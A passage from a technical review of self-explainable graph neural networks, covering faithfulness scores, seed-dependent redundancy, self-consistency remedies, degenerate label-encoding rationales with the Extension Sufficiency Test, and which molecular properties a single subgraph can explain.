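On BBBP, GISST had the highest accuracy, but its rationales were worse than random subgraphs on both scores. PIGNN-P's rationales scored best on BBBP and worst on BA-2Motifs. On BA-2Motifs, PIGNN-P classified every graph correctly, but deleting the rationale changed almost no predictions, and the rationale alone gave the wrong label more than half the time.

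Christiansen and colleagues excluded ProtGNN on the two synthetic datasets because its accuracy was too low, which leaves 14 combinations of network and dataset. The average Fid− was better than that of random subgraphs in 11 of them, but the average Fid+ was better in only 7. These rationales are therefore usually more sufficient than random subgraphs, but more necessary in only half of the combinations. Many of the standard deviations are above 0.1, so the individual comparisons are weak evidence.

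The study did not include GSAT or any causal method, and two of its three networks were prototype networks. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the rationales of such networks may be faithful to the prototypes but lose that faithfulness when the method translates a prototype back into atoms and bonds. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), who were promoting a rival method, report in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* that masking the most important prototypes of ProtGNN and a related network hardly changes the predictions, which casts doubt on the prototypes too.

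### Why the scores are not interchangeable

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa et al., 2025) shows that seven common scores share one form. Each combines a set of permitted changes to the graph with a measure of how much the output shifts. For some networks and graphs, the paper proves, choosing a different set can move the score by as much as its whole range. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the paper reporting it states which changes it used. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues warn that a bank could choose the changes that make its explanations look best and withhold that choice from customers.

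They tested this in practice by scoring the sufficiency of three networks on Motif2, a synthetic dataset in which a motif determines the label. One set of changes replaced the complement with that of another graph and also deleted random edges. The other only deleted a fixed number of edges from the complement. On graphs like those in training, GSAT scored 78 and LECI, a method with adversarial training, scored 81 under the first set. Under the second, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. The gaps are about as large as the standard deviations, so the experiment is weak evidence that the ranking reverses, and the proof is stronger support.

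They also found that neither necessity score, Fid+ or RFid+, falls when a selector pads its rationale with irrelevant edges. Suppose only one edge in a rationale affects the prediction. Fid+ deletes the whole rationale, so it always deletes that edge, however many irrelevant edges surround it. RFid+ deletes each edge with the same probability, say 0.3, so the important edge disappears in 30 per cent of draws whether the rationale has 2 edges or 200.

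Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges from the rationale. With two deletions, a rationale with 4 edges loses its important edge half the time, and one with 20 edges loses it a tenth of the time. This number has to be the same for every graph in the dataset. If it grew with the rationale, the blind spot would return, and if it grew with the graph, the score would depend on the size of the complement. In their experiments, they set it to 30 per cent of the average number of edges per graph.

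One test used GSAT's rationales for Motif2, keeping either the top 30 or the top 90 per cent of the edges. The larger, padded rationales scored slightly better on RFid+, at 21 against 18 for the small ones. The new score fell from 54 for the small rationales to 34 for the large ones.

### Can a network be perfectly faithful?

For many ordinary graph networks, the only perfectly faithful explanation is the whole input graph, which is useless because it is the same whatever the network has learned. Azzolin and colleagues prove this for injective networks, which give different outputs for different graphs. If every bond in a molecule affects the output, however slightly, a strictly sufficient explanation has to include them all.

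Rationale networks can escape this result because their predictor is supposed to receive only a part of the graph. Azzolin and colleagues list four design rules that help to enforce it:

- The selector gives unselected edges a weight of exactly zero.
- The final pooling covers only the atoms of the rationale, or at least weights atoms by the importance of their edges.
- The predictor receives the original atom features instead of the selector's vectors.
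- No layer mixes distant parts of the graph, as some networks do by adding an artificial node connected to every atom.

None of the six methods examined follows all four rules. GSAT follows the third, and some versions also follow the fourth. The study then added the missing rules to the methods and measured accuracy and faithfulness. Faithfulness here is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, both scaled so that higher is better.

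Across the datasets where a subgraph could plausibly explain the label, restricting pooling improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in 4. On BBBP, it raised GSAT's faithfulness from 27 to 33 out of 100. Zero weights raised the faithfulness of RAGE, another rationale network, from 33 to 46 and its accuracy from 82 to 84 per cent. But on Motif2, zero weights reduced GSAT's accuracy from 92 to 53 per cent and its faithfulness from 61 to 24, probably because gradients pass poorly through exact zeros.

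The results were worse on LBAPcore, a molecular dataset for testing out-of-distribution prediction. With every applicable rule in place, LECI's faithfulness fell from 43 to 21 and CIGA's from 33 to 23, while GSAT's barely changed. The weights tended to be nearly identical across the molecule. Plain GIN, which selects no rationale, scored 69.7 on the prediction task, compared with 71 for LECI, 70 for GSAT and 69 for CIGA, so concentrating on a subgraph offered little benefit.

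### What this means for invariance across domains

The causal methods described earlier try to find the part of a graph whose link to the label is the same in every domain. Azzolin and colleagues prove that finding this part is not enough to make predictions invariant across domains. Even if the selector identifies exactly the right motif, the prediction depends on the domain if it still responds to changes in the rest of the graph, which varies between domains. A network with a perfect explanation AUC may therefore still be using a shortcut.

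They also bound how much a network's fit changes between domains. The fit is the average probability that the network gives to the true label. Up to constants,

change in fit ≤ errors in the selected edges + errors in the selected features + insufficiency

with each term added up over the old and the new domain. The bound assumes that the network's output changes at a limited rate when its input changes.

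To test this relationship in practice, they plotted three networks (LECI, CIGA and GSAT) on three synthetic datasets. The sum of plausibility and faithfulness had a correlation of −0.83 with the change in fit and −0.74 with the change in accuracy, so better rationales went with smaller changes. The plot has only nine points, and the sum doesn't separate faithfulness from plausibility. A small change in fit also doesn't guarantee good predictions, since a network that guesses in both domains shows no change.

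### Different seeds, different rationales

The random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that the same method trained with different seeds gives different rationales. They attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the penalty on the selector is too weak to keep irrelevant edges out of the rationale, and each network includes different ones.

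An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A molecule has 30 bonds, of which 3 determine the label, and the penalty allows a network to select 12. Two networks both find the 3 bonds and select 9 more at random from the remaining 27. On average they have 3 of these random picks in common, so they share 6 of the 18 bonds that at least one of them selected. If the penalty allowed only 4 bonds, they would share about 3 of the 5 that at least one of them selected.

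A stronger penalty may help, but the right strength is hard to choose. Tai and colleagues give two reasons in their 2026 summary of this work. A penalty that suits one molecule can be too weak for another. Developers also choose the penalty by validation accuracy, which may not fall when the model keeps irrelevant edges.

SMGNN shows what a direct size penalty achieves. It comes from *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, by Azzolin and colleagues, and has the loss

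cross-entropy + β × (sum of the edge weights) / (number of edges)

If 3 of 30 bonds have weight 1 and the others have 0.2, the second factor is (3 + 5.4)/30 = 0.28. This factor pushes every edge towards 0 equally, whereas GSAT's penalty pulls irrelevant edges towards r. Tai and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds. On Mutag, SMGNN's weights averaged 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, compared with 89 ± 9 for attention without a penalty and 73 ± 15 for CAL. The small masks came with lower accuracy, as SMGNN labelled 89.5 per cent of the molecules correctly and GSAT 92.4 per cent. On BA-2Motifs, SMGNN's accuracy averaged 95.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so at least one seed must have failed badly.

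When they also varied β for SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, accuracy was about 95 to 97 per cent with weak penalties, 93 per cent at β = 0.5 and 81 per cent at β = 1. A penalty that is too strong can even make the rationale signal the label without containing the evidence for it. The next section covers this problem and a benchmark that tests the faithfulness scores themselves.

As a partial remedy, the 2025 study proposes an ensemble that combines the masks of several networks, so that edges on which they disagree count for less. In the invented example, all five networks of an ensemble select each of the 3 important bonds, but all five select a given irrelevant bond only 0.4 per cent of the time. Real networks make more similar mistakes than those in the example. For instance, many networks may overrate a bond next to a nitro group because it shares an atom with the group.

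In the 2026 experiments, ensembles of five networks raised accuracy on BA-2Motifs from 97.1 to 100 per cent for attention, from 91.9 to 98.1 for CAL and from 95.5 to 100 for SMGNN. They took five times as much computation as a single network.

### Running a network on its own rationale

A single trained network can also give the same edges inconsistent weights. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, fed a network's rationale back into the same network and compared the two sets of edge weights. They tested SMGNN and GSAT on BA-2Motifs, 3MR, Benzene and Mutag. The weights of edges annotated as important hardly changed, and most of the differences were on edges annotated as unimportant.

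According to their follow-up paper, the direct cause is message passing. On the second run, many of the messages between atoms are weaker, which changes the atom vectors and therefore the bond scores. This doesn't explain why important edges are stable. Tai and colleagues propose that the network learns a firm signal for or against some edges, while the other edges' scores depend on their surroundings.

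Tai and colleagues tested this on SMGNN by measuring the correlation between the change in an edge's score and the average change in the scores of neighbouring edges. With a weak penalty, the correlation was higher for unimportant edges than for important ones. As the penalty grew, the correlation rose for important edges, and at β = 1 it could exceed the correlation for unimportant edges. This evidence is suggestive, and Tai and colleagues do not claim a causal proof. Neighbouring edges share an atom whose vector enters both scores, so their scores would tend to change together under other explanations too.

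### Fine-tuning and post-processing

To remove the inconsistency, the ICLR 2026 paper proposes freezing the encoder after ordinary training and continuing to train the selector and the final classifier with an additional loss, the sum of the absolute differences between the first and second masks. Self-consistency implies faithfulness, because if the second mask equals the first, the predictor receives the same weighted graph and must make the same prediction. The project page of Tai and colleagues presents self-consistency as a consequence of faithfulness, but that does not strictly follow, since two different masks can also lead to the same prediction.

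The follow-up paper proposes self-denoising, which needs no further training of the selector. It runs the network twice and lowers the weight of each edge in proportion to the change:

new weight = weight × (1 − η × change), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose an irrelevant edge falls from 0.85 to 0.45 on the second run, while an important one falls from 0.80 to 0.78. With η = 1, their new weights are 0.51 and 0.78, so the important edge now ranks first. Any η above about 0.15 would reverse the order.

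The table compares explanation AUCs for the original networks, self-denoising and self-consistency fine-tuning. All use a GIN backbone and ten seeds.

| Method | Benzene, original | Denoised | Fine-tuned | Mutag, original | Denoised | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention without a penalty | 83.5 | 87.4 | 85.1 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 81.8 |
| CAL | 77.6 | 79.1 | 88.7 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
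| SMGNN | 84.4 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| GSAT | 90.7 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 |

With GIN, denoising raised the average AUC in all 16 combinations of method and dataset, by up to 3.9 points, and took only 4 to 6 per cent more computation. Most of the gains on Mutag and BA-2Motifs were well under 1 point because the scores were already close to 100. Denoising before ensembling worked better than ensembling alone, so the two seem to correct partly different errors.

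Without a size penalty, fine-tuning can fail by keeping nearly the whole graph. On Mutag, the attention network's average weight rose to 99.99 per cent and its AUC fell by 10 points. A mask that keeps everything is perfectly self-consistent, and Fid− was exactly 0 here. With a size penalty, the same network reached an AUC of 98.3 with weights averaging 10 per cent. GSAT's fine-tuned masks on Benzene also grew, from 57 to 74 per cent, although their AUC improved. Self-consistency alone therefore doesn't remove redundancy.

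Denoising changes the input to the predictor, so Tai and colleagues also retrain the classifier on the new masks for ten epochs. Accuracy then rose in nearly every case, by up to 8 points. Without retraining, accuracy changed little. Their tables don't include classifiers retrained on the original masks, so the gain may come more from retraining than from the denoised masks. Fidelity sometimes got worse. For CAL with a GraphSAGE backbone on Benzene, denoising raised Fid− from 6 to 15 per cent. Tai and colleagues attribute such results to the unfamiliar masks and to CAL's design, which uses the full graph for its final prediction.

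Neither remedy can detect an error that every run repeats. A shortcut with a strong signal would get the same high weight on both passes and from most seeds, so denoising, fine-tuning and ensembles would all tend to keep it. None of the four datasets contains a planted shortcut to test this.

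## Can a rationale reveal the label without explaining it?

A selector that receives the whole molecule can predict the label itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of atoms, even if those atoms have no effect on the property. Such a rationale, called degenerate, is small and leads to the right prediction but leaves out the evidence for it. Stability checks can miss the problem because a network can use an arbitrary code consistently.

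### The problem in text classification

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) described degenerate rationales in models that select words from a text and predict from them. In its simplest example, the selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then get every label right from the word's position alone, even though the word doesn't explain the label.

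A selector can also reveal the label through punctuation. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and the selector picks a full stop from each positive review and a comma from each negative one. The rationale then carries 1 bit of information about the label and only 1 bit about the text, so its information bottleneck score is 1 − β, the highest any rationale can reach. The words that express an opinion vary from review to review, so they carry more information about the text and score lower.

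The researchers tested the 2016 model of Lei and colleagues for this problem, using reviews of a beer's appearance. They limited the rationale to about 20 per cent of the words in at most three pieces. The model mostly selected colour words. From a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it kept only the dark-brown colour. Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so a selector could use some colours as a code for good ratings and others for bad ones. Accuracy was 76.4 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for a model that received the full text. This is only indirect evidence, since a beer's colour may itself help predict its rating.

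In a second, clearer experiment, the researchers gave the selector the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text, which made it easy to pass the label on. With 10 per cent of the words selected, accuracy rose from 82.1 to 87.1 per cent, close to the 87.6 per cent reached with the full text. But the share of selected words that matched the human annotations fell from 86 to 68 per cent.

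Their remedy is a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector gets a penalty unless this network does clearly worse than the main predictor:

penalty = max( loss from the rationale − loss from the complement + h, 0 )

With a margin h of 0.5, a rationale loss of 0.2 and a complement loss of 0.3 give a penalty of 0.4. If the complement loss rises to 0.8, the penalty is zero. A selector that picks only punctuation leaves the evidence in the complement, so it receives the full penalty.

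In the second experiment, this remedy raised the agreement with annotations back to 86 per cent and kept accuracy at 86.2 per cent. Some evidence remained in the unselected words. On shorter reviews that discussed only appearance, a network could still predict the label from those words with 73.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.8 per cent without the remedy and about 51 per cent from guessing.

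### A graph example with four colours

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows with a synthetic dataset that the same thing can happen in graph networks. Each graph has red and blue nodes with random connections, and its label is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, which have no neighbours and no effect on the label.

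A network can classify these graphs perfectly as follows:

- The selector compares the number of red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes, and the green node otherwise.
- The predictor outputs "positive" if it receives the violet node and "negative" if it receives the green one.

The user sees a green or violet node as the reason for the prediction, although both colors occur in every graph and so cannot distinguish the classes. The selector does all the counting of red and blue nodes, which never appear in the rationale. The color code is also arbitrary, because a second network could use green for positive and violet for negative and be just as accurate. The same rationale can therefore stand for opposite labels.

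### Why the training losses allow it

Azzolin and colleagues prove that degenerate rationales can reach the lowest possible expected loss for GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. The theorem applies if every graph contains one node for each label, like the green and violet nodes here. The selector picks the node for the correct label, and the predictor maps that node back to the label.

The classification loss is then zero, so only the penalty on the rationale matters. For four of the five methods, that penalty depends on how many nodes have high weights, and a single node is the smallest rationale possible. For a molecule of 20 atoms, the table compares the penalty on one arbitrary atom with the penalty on a three-atom nitro group, both before multiplication by β.

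| Method | One arbitrary atom | Nitro group |
|---|---|---|
| GSAT, r = 0.7 | 0.36 nats | 1.07 nats |
| SMGNN | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| CAL | 0 | 0 |

GSAT and SMGNN thus favour the arbitrary atom. LRI and GMT-lin use the same kind of penalty as GSAT. CAL has no size penalty, so the two rationales score the same.

CAL's complement term, which rewards predicting every label with equal probability, doesn't prevent a rationale from revealing the label without explaining it. The complement's classifier can learn to give equal probabilities for every input, even if the complement contains all the evidence. If the model also represents every complement as a vector of zeros, swapping complements between graphs has no effect. In the text model, by contrast, the complement predictor is trained to predict the label, and the selector is trained to make it fail.

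The theorem assumes that the graph determines the label without error, that the rationale is never empty and that the selector is hard. A hard selector gives selected nodes a weight of 1 and all other nodes a fixed background weight, which is 0 for SMGNN and CAL and r for the other three methods. Real selectors also output weights in between, but Azzolin and colleagues argue that assuming a hard selector is reasonable because many methods push the weights towards the two extremes.

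Soft weights would not rule out a code. With r = 0.7, raising one node from 0.70 to 0.71 adds only about 0.0002 nats to GSAT's penalty, and a predictor that received the weights directly could learn to detect the difference. The noise in GSAT's training would hide a difference this small, but it doesn't hide the hard code, because a node with a keep probability of 1 always gets a weight of exactly 1, while a node at 0.7 always gets less. If GSAT drew weights of only 0 or 1, both nodes would be fully present in 70 per cent of the draws, and in those draws the predictor could not tell which one the selector had marked.

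The theorem also places no limit on what the selector can compute, but real selectors are limited. The green node has no neighbours, so in GIN it would never receive information about the red and blue nodes. Azzolin and colleagues ran their experiments with a backbone called ACR, in which every layer also gives each node the sum of all the node vectors in the graph. In a molecule, a two-layer GIN selector could use an atom as a code only for evidence within two bonds of it. A backbone without such global sums should therefore be less prone to codes that lie far from the evidence.

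A second theorem covers datasets without such universal nodes. Each label gets its own collection of subgraphs, and every graph must contain at least one subgraph from the collection for its label. If the true rationale is at least as large as any of these subgraphs, the degenerate solution's loss is equal to or lower than the true rationale's. Molecular datasets easily meet these conditions because nearly all organic molecules contain carbon and hydrogen, so a selector could mark a carbon atom in one class and a hydrogen atom in the other.

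Both theorems show only that such solutions exist and that the loss doesn't penalise them. Training may still find a better rationale.

### Adding the rest of the graph back

The usual faithfulness scores can fail on the four-colour network. Take a negative graph, whose rationale is the green node:

- Fid− runs the network on the rationale alone. With no red or blue nodes the count is a tie, which the network labels negative, so the rationale appears sufficient.
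- Fid+ deletes the rationale. The predictor loses its signal and becomes uncertain, so the rationale appears necessary.
- The random-edge scores delete only edges, which don't affect the number of red and blue nodes.

Necessity scores can't detect this kind of failure, because the predictor does depend on the green node. The rationale is misleading because it doesn't show that the selector did the counting.

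An earlier test, EVAL-X, scores a rationale with a separate predictor. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposed it after showing that a selector and predictor trained together can hide predictions in the explanation. The separate predictor learns from arbitrary subsets of the input, so it cannot learn the selector's code. Azzolin and colleagues cite later work showing that EVAL-X can still accept degenerate rationales, and they doubt that it suits graphs. If a graph is labelled positive when it has more blue nodes than red, one with five blue and four red nodes keeps its positive label in training even after random deletion removes two blue ones, so the predictor would learn from contradictory examples.

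Their own score, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), works as follows:

1. Keep all of the rationale.
2. Keep each other node with a probability of one half, then do the same for each remaining edge outside the rationale.
3. Run the whole network, including the selector, on this graph.
4. Repeat this many times (50 in the main experiments) and take the largest change in the output.

EST rejects a rationale if any of the 50 graphs changes the predicted label or makes the network highly uncertain (for example, a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6 when there are two labels). Many other scores average over the changes, so a rare but revealing change has little effect on the score.

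Suppose a graph has three blue and two red nodes, and the violet node is its rationale. Half the time, random deletion leaves at least as many red nodes as blue ones, which switches the prediction to negative. Fifty attempts will almost certainly include such a case. In a graph with 40 blue and 20 red nodes, a random deletion switches the prediction less than 1 per cent of the time, so 50 attempts would include a switch for only about 30 per cent of such graphs.

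### How often the scores miss bad rationales

Developers can also deliberately train a network to give misleading rationales while still predicting well. Azzolin and colleagues used such networks to test the scores, because the rationales were known to be bad. They trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN on four datasets: the coloured nodes, the handwritten digits, Mutag and sentences labelled by sentiment. They added one comma and one full stop to every graph in the sentiment data as separate nodes.

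The table gives the percentage of bad rationales that each score rejected, as a range over the three networks. Higher is better. A dash means the rationales had no edges to delete.

| Score | Coloured nodes | Digits | Mutag | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| RFid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| RFid+ | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – |
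| Complement swap | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Five of the scores, all but RFid+ and EST, missed more than 90 per cent of the bad rationales for at least one network and dataset. RFid+ could be computed on only two of the datasets. The best of the older scores also varied between datasets. Fid+ rejected only about 5 per cent of the bad rationales on Mutag, while the score that replaces the complement with one from another molecule rejected 99 per cent there but almost none on the coloured nodes. EST was best or close to best throughout, but it still missed about half of the bad rationales on the coloured nodes. With more random graphs for GSAT on this dataset, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65 per cent, while the other scores stayed at about 17 per cent or did not improve.

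A score could also do well in this table by rejecting everything. To check for this, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks whose rationales contained all the relevant nodes, such as all the blue nodes in a positive graph. EST rejected between 1 and 7 per cent of these rationales, and Fid− between 1 and 22 per cent. The complement swap rejected 35 to 93 per cent, so much of its success on Mutag may come from rejecting too many rationales.

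The check covered only the coloured nodes and the digits, where the correct answer is known. EST may reject more good rationales for molecules. Deleting half the atoms outside a rationale usually leaves fragments that aren't real molecules, and a network may change its prediction only because the input is unfamiliar. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to trust a misleading rationale than to reject a good one.

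EST also can't detect redundancy. A rationale that contains everything the network needs will pass even if it includes many irrelevant nodes, because adding more of the graph won't change the prediction. The whole graph always passes, since there is nothing left to add.

If EST could try every possible graph instead of a random sample, it would accept only rationales that guarantee the prediction no matter which other parts of the graph are put back. The minimal ones are called prime implicants. In a graph with ten blue and four red nodes, any five blue nodes form one, since at most four red nodes can join them. It is still an open question whether prime implicants can themselves be degenerate.

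### What happens in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the three methods with their normal losses, choosing settings that favour small rationales without a large loss of accuracy. The theorem does not cover DIR, because DIR always keeps a fixed share of the graph. To test DIR, they reduced this share from at least half to between 1 and 10 per cent. The table gives average accuracy and the percentage of rationales that EST rejected. They measured rejections only for networks that predicted well.

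| Data | GSAT, accuracy | Rejected | DIR, accuracy | Rejected | SMGNN, accuracy | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 100.0 | 59.3 | 98.0 | 70.2 | 98.9 | 86.8 |
| Digits | 94.7 | 2.4 | 20.0 | – | 86.8 | 99.5 |
| Mutag | 80.6 | 64.5 | 53.5 | – | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Sentiment | 84.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 49.5 | 83.0 | 4.3 |

Some networks did learn degenerate rationales. On the coloured nodes, one DIR network selected the violet node for negative graphs and roughly one blue node for positive ones. One SMGNN network selected the green and violet nodes for negative graphs and nothing for positive ones. The theorem rules out empty rationales, but in practice a network can use one to encode a label, and it incurs no size penalty. Fid− accepted all of the SMGNN network's negative rationales, while EST rejected 99 per cent of them.

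EST rejects any rationale that leaves out something the network needs, so a rejected rationale isn't always degenerate. One GSAT network on the coloured nodes usually selected a single red node for negative graphs and a single blue node for positive graphs. These are the right kinds of node, but the rationale doesn't show that the network has to count all the red and blue nodes. EST rejected 59 per cent of this network's rationales, while Fid− rejected only 0.9 per cent.

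On the digits, GSAT selected the whole digit and some of the background, with an explanation AUC of 82.5. SMGNN highlighted the background and had an AUC of 43.2, which is worse than random weights. In some runs, SMGNN's weights had collapsed and no node reached the threshold for the rationale, so Azzolin and colleagues rescaled the weights within each graph to choose the nodes. A user would see these nodes highlighted after rescaling, even though their original weights barely differed from those of the other nodes.

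The sentiment results show why a low rejection rate isn't enough. GSAT's weights were all close to 1, so its rationale was the whole graph, which passes EST automatically. SMGNN mostly highlighted words with emotional content, so its low rate is a better result. DIR labelled 82.5 per cent of the sentences correctly when limited to 10 per cent of the nodes, and 84.3 per cent when it kept 60 per cent. In one DIR network, the rationales were consistently the comma and the full stop for negative sentences, and often common function words for positive ones. The sentiment averages leave out one failed run each for DIR and SMGNN.

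On Mutag, the dataset that matters most to chemists, GSAT and SMGNN both tended to highlight single atoms, such as carbon, that reveal little about mutagenicity on their own. SMGNN sometimes gave the same rationale for both classes. EST's strictness may explain some of the rejections but not all of them, since Fid−, which tests only the rationale itself, also rejected 51 per cent of GSAT's rationales and 62 per cent of SMGNN's.

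These results don't contradict GSAT's explanation AUC of 99 on Mutag. The AUC covers only annotated mutagens and depends only on how their bonds rank, while EST covers both classes and tests whether the atoms above a threshold are enough for the prediction. The highest-ranked atoms may well belong to a nitro group even though the network also relies on the rest of the molecule. The backbones and settings also differed, so part of the gap may come from the networks themselves.

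### Remedies for graph networks

Azzolin and colleagues conclude from their GSAT results that sharing one encoder between the selector and predictor, as GSAT and some text methods do, doesn't rule out degeneration.

They also doubt that a complement predictor would be enough for graphs, because it pushes the selector to include everything that helps predict the label, which may add shortcuts and redundant parts. They also cite DIR, which has a complement classifier and still produced degenerate rationales. But DIR is a weak test, because it doesn't train the selector to make that classifier fail. In the coloured-node example, a proper complement predictor would soon learn to count red and blue nodes, and the selector could stop it only by including enough of them in the rationale, which a very small size limit would make impossible.

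### Too much pressure and too little

The redundancy that Tai and colleagues described in 2025 comes from too weak a size penalty, but too strong a penalty can exclude the evidence from the selected subgraph.

Tai and colleagues (2026) treat the size penalty as a limit on the sum of the edge weights. When the limit is high, the important edges get high weights, but so do many irrelevant ones. As the limit falls, the selector first lowers the weights of irrelevant edges. If three bonds determine the label and the limit is two, they can't all have a weight of 1. Either the predictor receives weaker evidence, or the selector passes the label on in a way that takes less total weight.

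Accuracy may not show whether a rationale explains the label or only reveals it. When Azzolin and colleagues made SMGNN's penalties 100 times stronger, its accuracy fell only from 89.9 to 86.8 per cent on the digits, less than the variation between runs, and from 79.2 to 77.9 per cent on Mutag. Accuracy did fall sharply on BA-2Motifs under the strongest penalty. EST rejected the rationales of the strongly penalised networks 99.5 per cent of the time on the digits and 75.2 per cent of the time on Mutag. On the sentiment data, where SMGNN's penalty was unchanged, EST rejected its rationales 4.3 per cent of the time.

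This pattern fits with strong penalties causing degeneration, but it comes from comparing different datasets. The published results don't include rejection rates for the same networks with weaker penalties. Strong penalties also can't be the whole explanation, because EST rejected 64.5 per cent of GSAT's rationales on Mutag, where GSAT had its usual settings.

A developer who tunes the penalty by validation accuracy may therefore miss both problems, and needs a separate check for each. EST can show that a rationale leaves out evidence, and comparing networks trained with different seeds can show that it contains too much. The comparison might also expose some degenerate codes, since the choice of code is arbitrary. If half of the networks mark positive graphs with the green node and the other half with the violet one, their rationales will differ even though their predictions match.

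## Which chemical properties can a single subgraph explain?

A rationale network selects one part of a molecule to explain its prediction, whatever the property. This only makes sense if some part determines the property, which GSAT's theorem assumes is true for every graph. That is a fair approximation for some chemical properties, but others depend on the whole molecule, so even a perfectly trained network couldn't produce a good rationale for them.

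Mutagenicity comes closest to being explained by a single subgraph. In the Mutag annotations, one amino or nitro group is enough to explain a mutagenic label, wherever it sits in the molecule. Even this is a simplification. The smaller MUTAG collection, which Asim Debnath and colleagues published in 1991, consists of aromatic nitro compounds, so the presence of a nitro group can't explain why some are more mutagenic than others. Debnath and colleagues related mutagenicity to hydrophobicity and to the energies of the molecular orbitals, which depend on much more than one group.

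Solubility is closer to a sum of contributions from all parts of a molecule. Lee, Hyun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditional Graph Information Bottleneck for Molecular Relational Learning* that a hydroxyl group (OH) tends to make a molecule more soluble in water and a C–CF₃ group less so. But one such group doesn't determine solubility. Ethanol and 1-octanol each have one hydroxyl group, yet ethanol mixes with water in any proportion while 1-octanol barely dissolves, because it has eight carbon atoms to ethanol's two. Chemists commonly estimate lipophilicity, a molecule's preference for oil over water, by adding up a contribution from every atom or fragment.

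Other properties depend on counts, absences or the relation between distant parts. Lipinski's rule of five, a rule of thumb for drugs taken by mouth, allows at most five hydrogen-bond donors (mostly OH and NH groups). A fragment with six donors shows that a molecule breaks the limit, but no fragment can show that a molecule meets it, since the rest might contain more donors. Similarly, no fragment of a harmless molecule can show that the whole lacks a mutagenic group. Binding to a protein may require a charged nitrogen and an aromatic ring a certain distance apart. A rationale that highlights both but not the chain between them leaves out that distance.

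### The smallest part with the same label

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues define a *minimal explanation* (a "trivial explanation" in the preprint) as the smallest part of a graph that the network labels the same as the whole graph. They prove that, for GISST, GSAT, LRI and GMT, the expected loss is lowest exactly when every rationale is a minimal explanation.

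The proof assumes a hard selector, perfect accuracy and a predictor that gives the true label to any graph, including a fragment. All rationales that preserve the label then have the same classification loss, so their total losses differ only in the penalty, which for a hard selector counts the selected edges.

The assumption about the predictor excludes arbitrary codes like the green and violet nodes, because a predictor that applied the true rule to a lone violet node would not label it positive. The assumption is also hard to apply to chemistry, because an isolated nitro group has no measured mutagenicity.

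### When the smallest part guarantees the label

A *prime implicant* is a stricter kind of explanation, a minimal part of the graph that guarantees the label whichever of the other atoms and bonds are added back. Azzolin and colleagues prove that every minimal explanation is also a prime implicant if the label is positive and means "the graph contains X". For example, restoring the rest of a molecule can't remove a nitro group, so the smallest fragment with the positive label also guarantees it. The same reasoning applies to the label "at least two nitro groups".

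The two differ when a property depends on a sum. Suppose, for example, that each hydroxyl group adds 1 to a molecule's score, each carbon subtracts 0.3, and the molecule is soluble if the total is positive and insoluble if it is negative.

| Molecule | Score | Minimal explanation | Prime implicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol (2 carbons, 1 hydroxyl) | 0.4, soluble | The hydroxyl | The hydroxyl |
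| 1,6-hexanediol (6 carbons, 2 hydroxyls) | 0.2, soluble | Either hydroxyl | Both hydroxyls |
| 1-octanol (8 carbons, 1 hydroxyl) | −1.4, insoluble | Any carbon | Any four carbons |

One hydroxyl from hexanediol scores 1 by itself, but adding back the six carbons lowers the total to −0.8, so one hydroxyl doesn't guarantee solubility. A single carbon from octanol is enough to give the label "insoluble", but ethanol also contains carbon and is soluble. Four carbons are enough to outweigh octanol's hydroxyl (1 − 1.2 = −0.2), but there are 70 ways to choose four of its eight carbons, and no choice is better than another. None of these rationales shows a chemist that octanol's eight carbons together outweigh its one hydroxyl.

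When a label depends on the absence of a group, the two definitions can agree and still be useless. Suppose a molecule is harmful exactly when it contains an amino or nitro group. Any single atom of a harmless molecule then has the right label. It also guarantees that label, because adding back the rest of the molecule can't create a group that the whole molecule lacks. The network could highlight any atom as the reason the molecule is safe.

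Minimal explanations can also leave out reasons for a positive label. If a molecule has two nitro groups, either one alone is a minimal explanation. Deleting one leaves the other, so the prediction doesn't change and the rationale's necessity score is zero. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a rationale has non-zero necessity only if it overlaps with every prime implicant. The rationale for this molecule would therefore have to include at least part of each group, but the size penalty favours including only one group.

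Training networks to find prime implicants would not solve the problem. For the rule "every node has an edge", a prime implicant is a set of edges that touches every node, so it grows with the graph. In a triangle, it contains two of the three edges, while the minimal explanation contains only one. In general, finding and checking prime implicants requires running the network on every possible subgraph, which is feasible only for tiny molecules.

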